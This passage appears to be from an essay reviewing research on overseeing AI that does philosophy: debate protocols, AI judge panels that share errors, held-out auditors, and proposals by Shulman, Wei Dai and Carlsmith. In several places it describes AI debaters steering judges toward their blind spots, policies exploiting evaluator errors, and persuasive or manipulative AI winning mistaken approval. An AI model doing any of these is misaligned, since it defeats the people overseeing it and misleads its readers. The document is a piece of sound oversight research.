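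0.999⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 1/22,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on their assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computation. However, some correct arguments lose too. An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. The heap argument is extremely unstable, since raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.9999% raises that of the conclusion from almost zero to 99%. If an argument instead rests on five independent considerations, any three of which are enough, lowering the probability of each from 90% to 85% lowers that of the conclusion only from 99.1% to 97.3%. The method therefore favours philosophy that rests on several separate considerations over long deductions such as those in Spinoza's *Ethics*, even if the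 deductions are sound.

Stability was hard to define correctly. An error in the original definition undermined the main theorem in an earlier version of the paper, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error. They could tell something was wrong because the proof failed. A philosopher who formalises fairness or moral uncertainty has no comparable warning that the definition is wrong.

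Even a perfect protocol relies on people to answer the small questions at the end of a debate. Irving describes debate as a shortcut through a huge branching computation, where the debaters choose which branch to follow so that people needn't evaluate all of them. If people are systematically biased, the full computation may give the wrong answer, and reaching it faster doesn't help. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) discusses protocols that could tolerate some kinds of systematic error. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how Irving would choose the value of ε, a quantity in the assumptions about people that these protocols rely on.

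In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's research, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer a dispute towards the judge's blind spots. Voudouris proposes a jury of human judges as a partial remedy, but warns that a jury can amplify biases its members share.

### Sending agreement to outside verification

Zhou and Lin, who showed that AI judges often accept the same false claims, propose first testing a panel on claims with known answers. If its members accept the same false claims too often, the same judges re-examine every claim the panel accepts alongside a trusted text. The panel's past record triggers this second look, so it also covers claims on which the judges agree unanimously. Because the second look can only overturn an acceptance, it can't let through additional false claims.

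In tests with altered numbers, the panel's majority at first accepted 43% of the false claims. Re-examining only the claims that divided the judges reduced this to 20%, and re-examining every accepted claim reduced it to zero. But the panel had also rejected 42% of the true claims, which the method does not reconsider. When Zhou and Lin used a simple search tool to find the texts for a set of scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptances of true claims also fell, from 60% to about 30%.

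Someone could check parts of a philosophical essay against a trusted text, such as whether Kant held a view the essay attributes to him or whether an experiment found what the essay reports. That would make it harder to win approval by piling up impressive claims, the method that worked best for AI persuaders in political conversations. But there is no trusted text for checking the step from those facts to a moral conclusion.

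A panel's test result can also go out of date. When Zhou and Lin introduced new kinds of false claims after a panel had passed, the panel accepted as many as 43% of them. A policy's outputs keep changing during training, so a developer would have to repeat the test throughout.

### Evaluators kept out of training

A developer can keep one evaluator out of training and use it only to audit the finished policy. Training then never rewards the policy for exploiting errors that only that evaluator makes. The answer key served this purpose in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. A developer who saw only the judge's approval would have thought training without a critic was going well, and would not have known when to stop.

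Without an answer key, an audit reveals more of the evaluator's error when the auditor is more independent. In the earlier example, a single evaluator picks the best of 1,000 drafts and overrates it by 2.29 points on average. Suppose an auditor's errors are just as large and have correlation r with the evaluator's. On average, the auditor then overrates the chosen draft by 2.29r, and the developer sees only the gap between the two scores, which is 2.29(1 − r).

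| Correlation between errors | Evaluator overrates the draft by | Auditor overrates it by | Gap the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.29 | 0 | 2.29 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 2.06 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 |

An auditor kept out of training can still share errors with the evaluator used in training, so a close match between their scores could mean that the policy is good, or only that both make the same mistakes.

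An auditor also loses its independence if the developer keeps acting on its verdicts. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good policies, and the auditor's rating of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the developer releases the policy with the highest rating, it is running best-of-20 against the auditor, and that rating will be about 0.93 points too high on average.

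Wei Dai has recommended a similar separation for philosophy. Developers would train an AI in a way that doesn't directly reward plausible answers, and use plausibility only to detect mistakes. They would also need an independent reason to think the AI is good at philosophy, and finding one is the difficult part. One of Wei Dai's reasons for this separation is that people who start out confused can find any of several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on the path they take.

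### Methods that work where answers exist

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, thinks checks like these could achieve a great deal together. In an exchange with Wei Dai, Shulman argued that trustworthy AI could strengthen the processes that make science and prediction markets partly self-correcting. It would make consistency checks, cross-examination, test sets and forecasting far cheaper, and AI systems could apply them in parallel to every question, including philosophical ones. Shulman expects strong convergence if these methods can be made to work.

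Wei Dai replied that Shulman hadn't described the ideas in enough detail to assess, and that many new ideas in philosophy and AI safety don't work out. Wei Dai added that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that because the two seem to use different methods, it would be suspicious if the same AI techniques worked equally well for both. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* quotes this second point but argues, drawing on Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, that their methods largely overlap, so an AI that can do one should be able to do the other. If philosophy also advances in small steps instead of through rare geniuses, many copies of an AI could work on it at once.

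Bentham's Bulldog describes a more specific plan of Shulman's. Developers would train several AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then ask the best performers philosophical questions. Bentham's Bulldog considers this perhaps the most promising plan for AI philosophy, and gives about 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

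The plan has an advantage over a panel because it selects for correct answers and so doesn't reward persuasion. But it can't choose between ways of reasoning that do equally well on checkable questions. Two AIs could reason identically about mathematics and forecasting, while one trusts intuitions about particular moral cases and the other trusts general principles. They would get the same score but might disagree about whether to push the hiker in front of the boxcar. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning may not be enough without the right starting intuitions.

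As a further safeguard, Bentham's Bulldog suggests trusting answers that very different methods agree on. But AIs that learned their moral intuitions from the same human writing could agree on a common human mistake.

### Philosophy that people would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith questions whether philosophical disagreements always have an objectively right answer. For example, there may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practices to medical experiments on pigs, but people may still care a great deal how an AI extends them. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of it, but thinks it is harder to ensure they actually do it.

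On this view, an intuition that all evaluators share isn't automatically an error, since it may be part of what people would endorse on reflection. But a panel's approval is only a rough guide to what they would endorse, because reflection can change people's minds. The philosophers whose choices shifted between the "saved" and "die" wordings must have given at least one answer they wouldn't endorse on reflection, unless they thought the two options equally good.

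Carlsmith thinks ethics may be harder to check than other research that depends on argument. A developer can test a forecasting method on older or shorter-range forecasts, but ethics provides no such feedback. He still hopes that AI progress on research with measurable results will help with the rest by producing better ways to supervise difficult work, a better understanding of how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, and tools for seeing how an AI reached its answer. Such tools would allow a very different check from approval, because a developer could look for signs that a model was working out what its readers wanted to hear. Carlsmith presents these as directions for research and doesn't claim that any of them works for philosophy yet.

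The 2026 post on philosophical proofs is less optimistic. It argues that even a well-meaning AI could permanently set people on a wrong course if it were extremely persuasive and mistaken about ethics, and that having philosophers grade its arguments would only make it more persuasive. The post sketches an alternative that penalises an AI for winning provably mistaken approval, but expresses doubt that this would work. One problem is that the penalty would apply only where someone can prove a mistake, so an AI could learn to be careful there and remain just as persuasive about everything else.

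Carlsmith answers worries of this kind by arguing that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and usually recover, so a mistake is catastrophic only if it becomes permanent. He makes an exception for manipulation, because it could affect people's ability to notice and correct other mistakes. An AI might be unsure whether a certain way of presenting an issue is manipulative, and might also be able to predict how people will answer each wording of the question. It then can't settle the matter by asking them, because its choice of wording would decide the answer.
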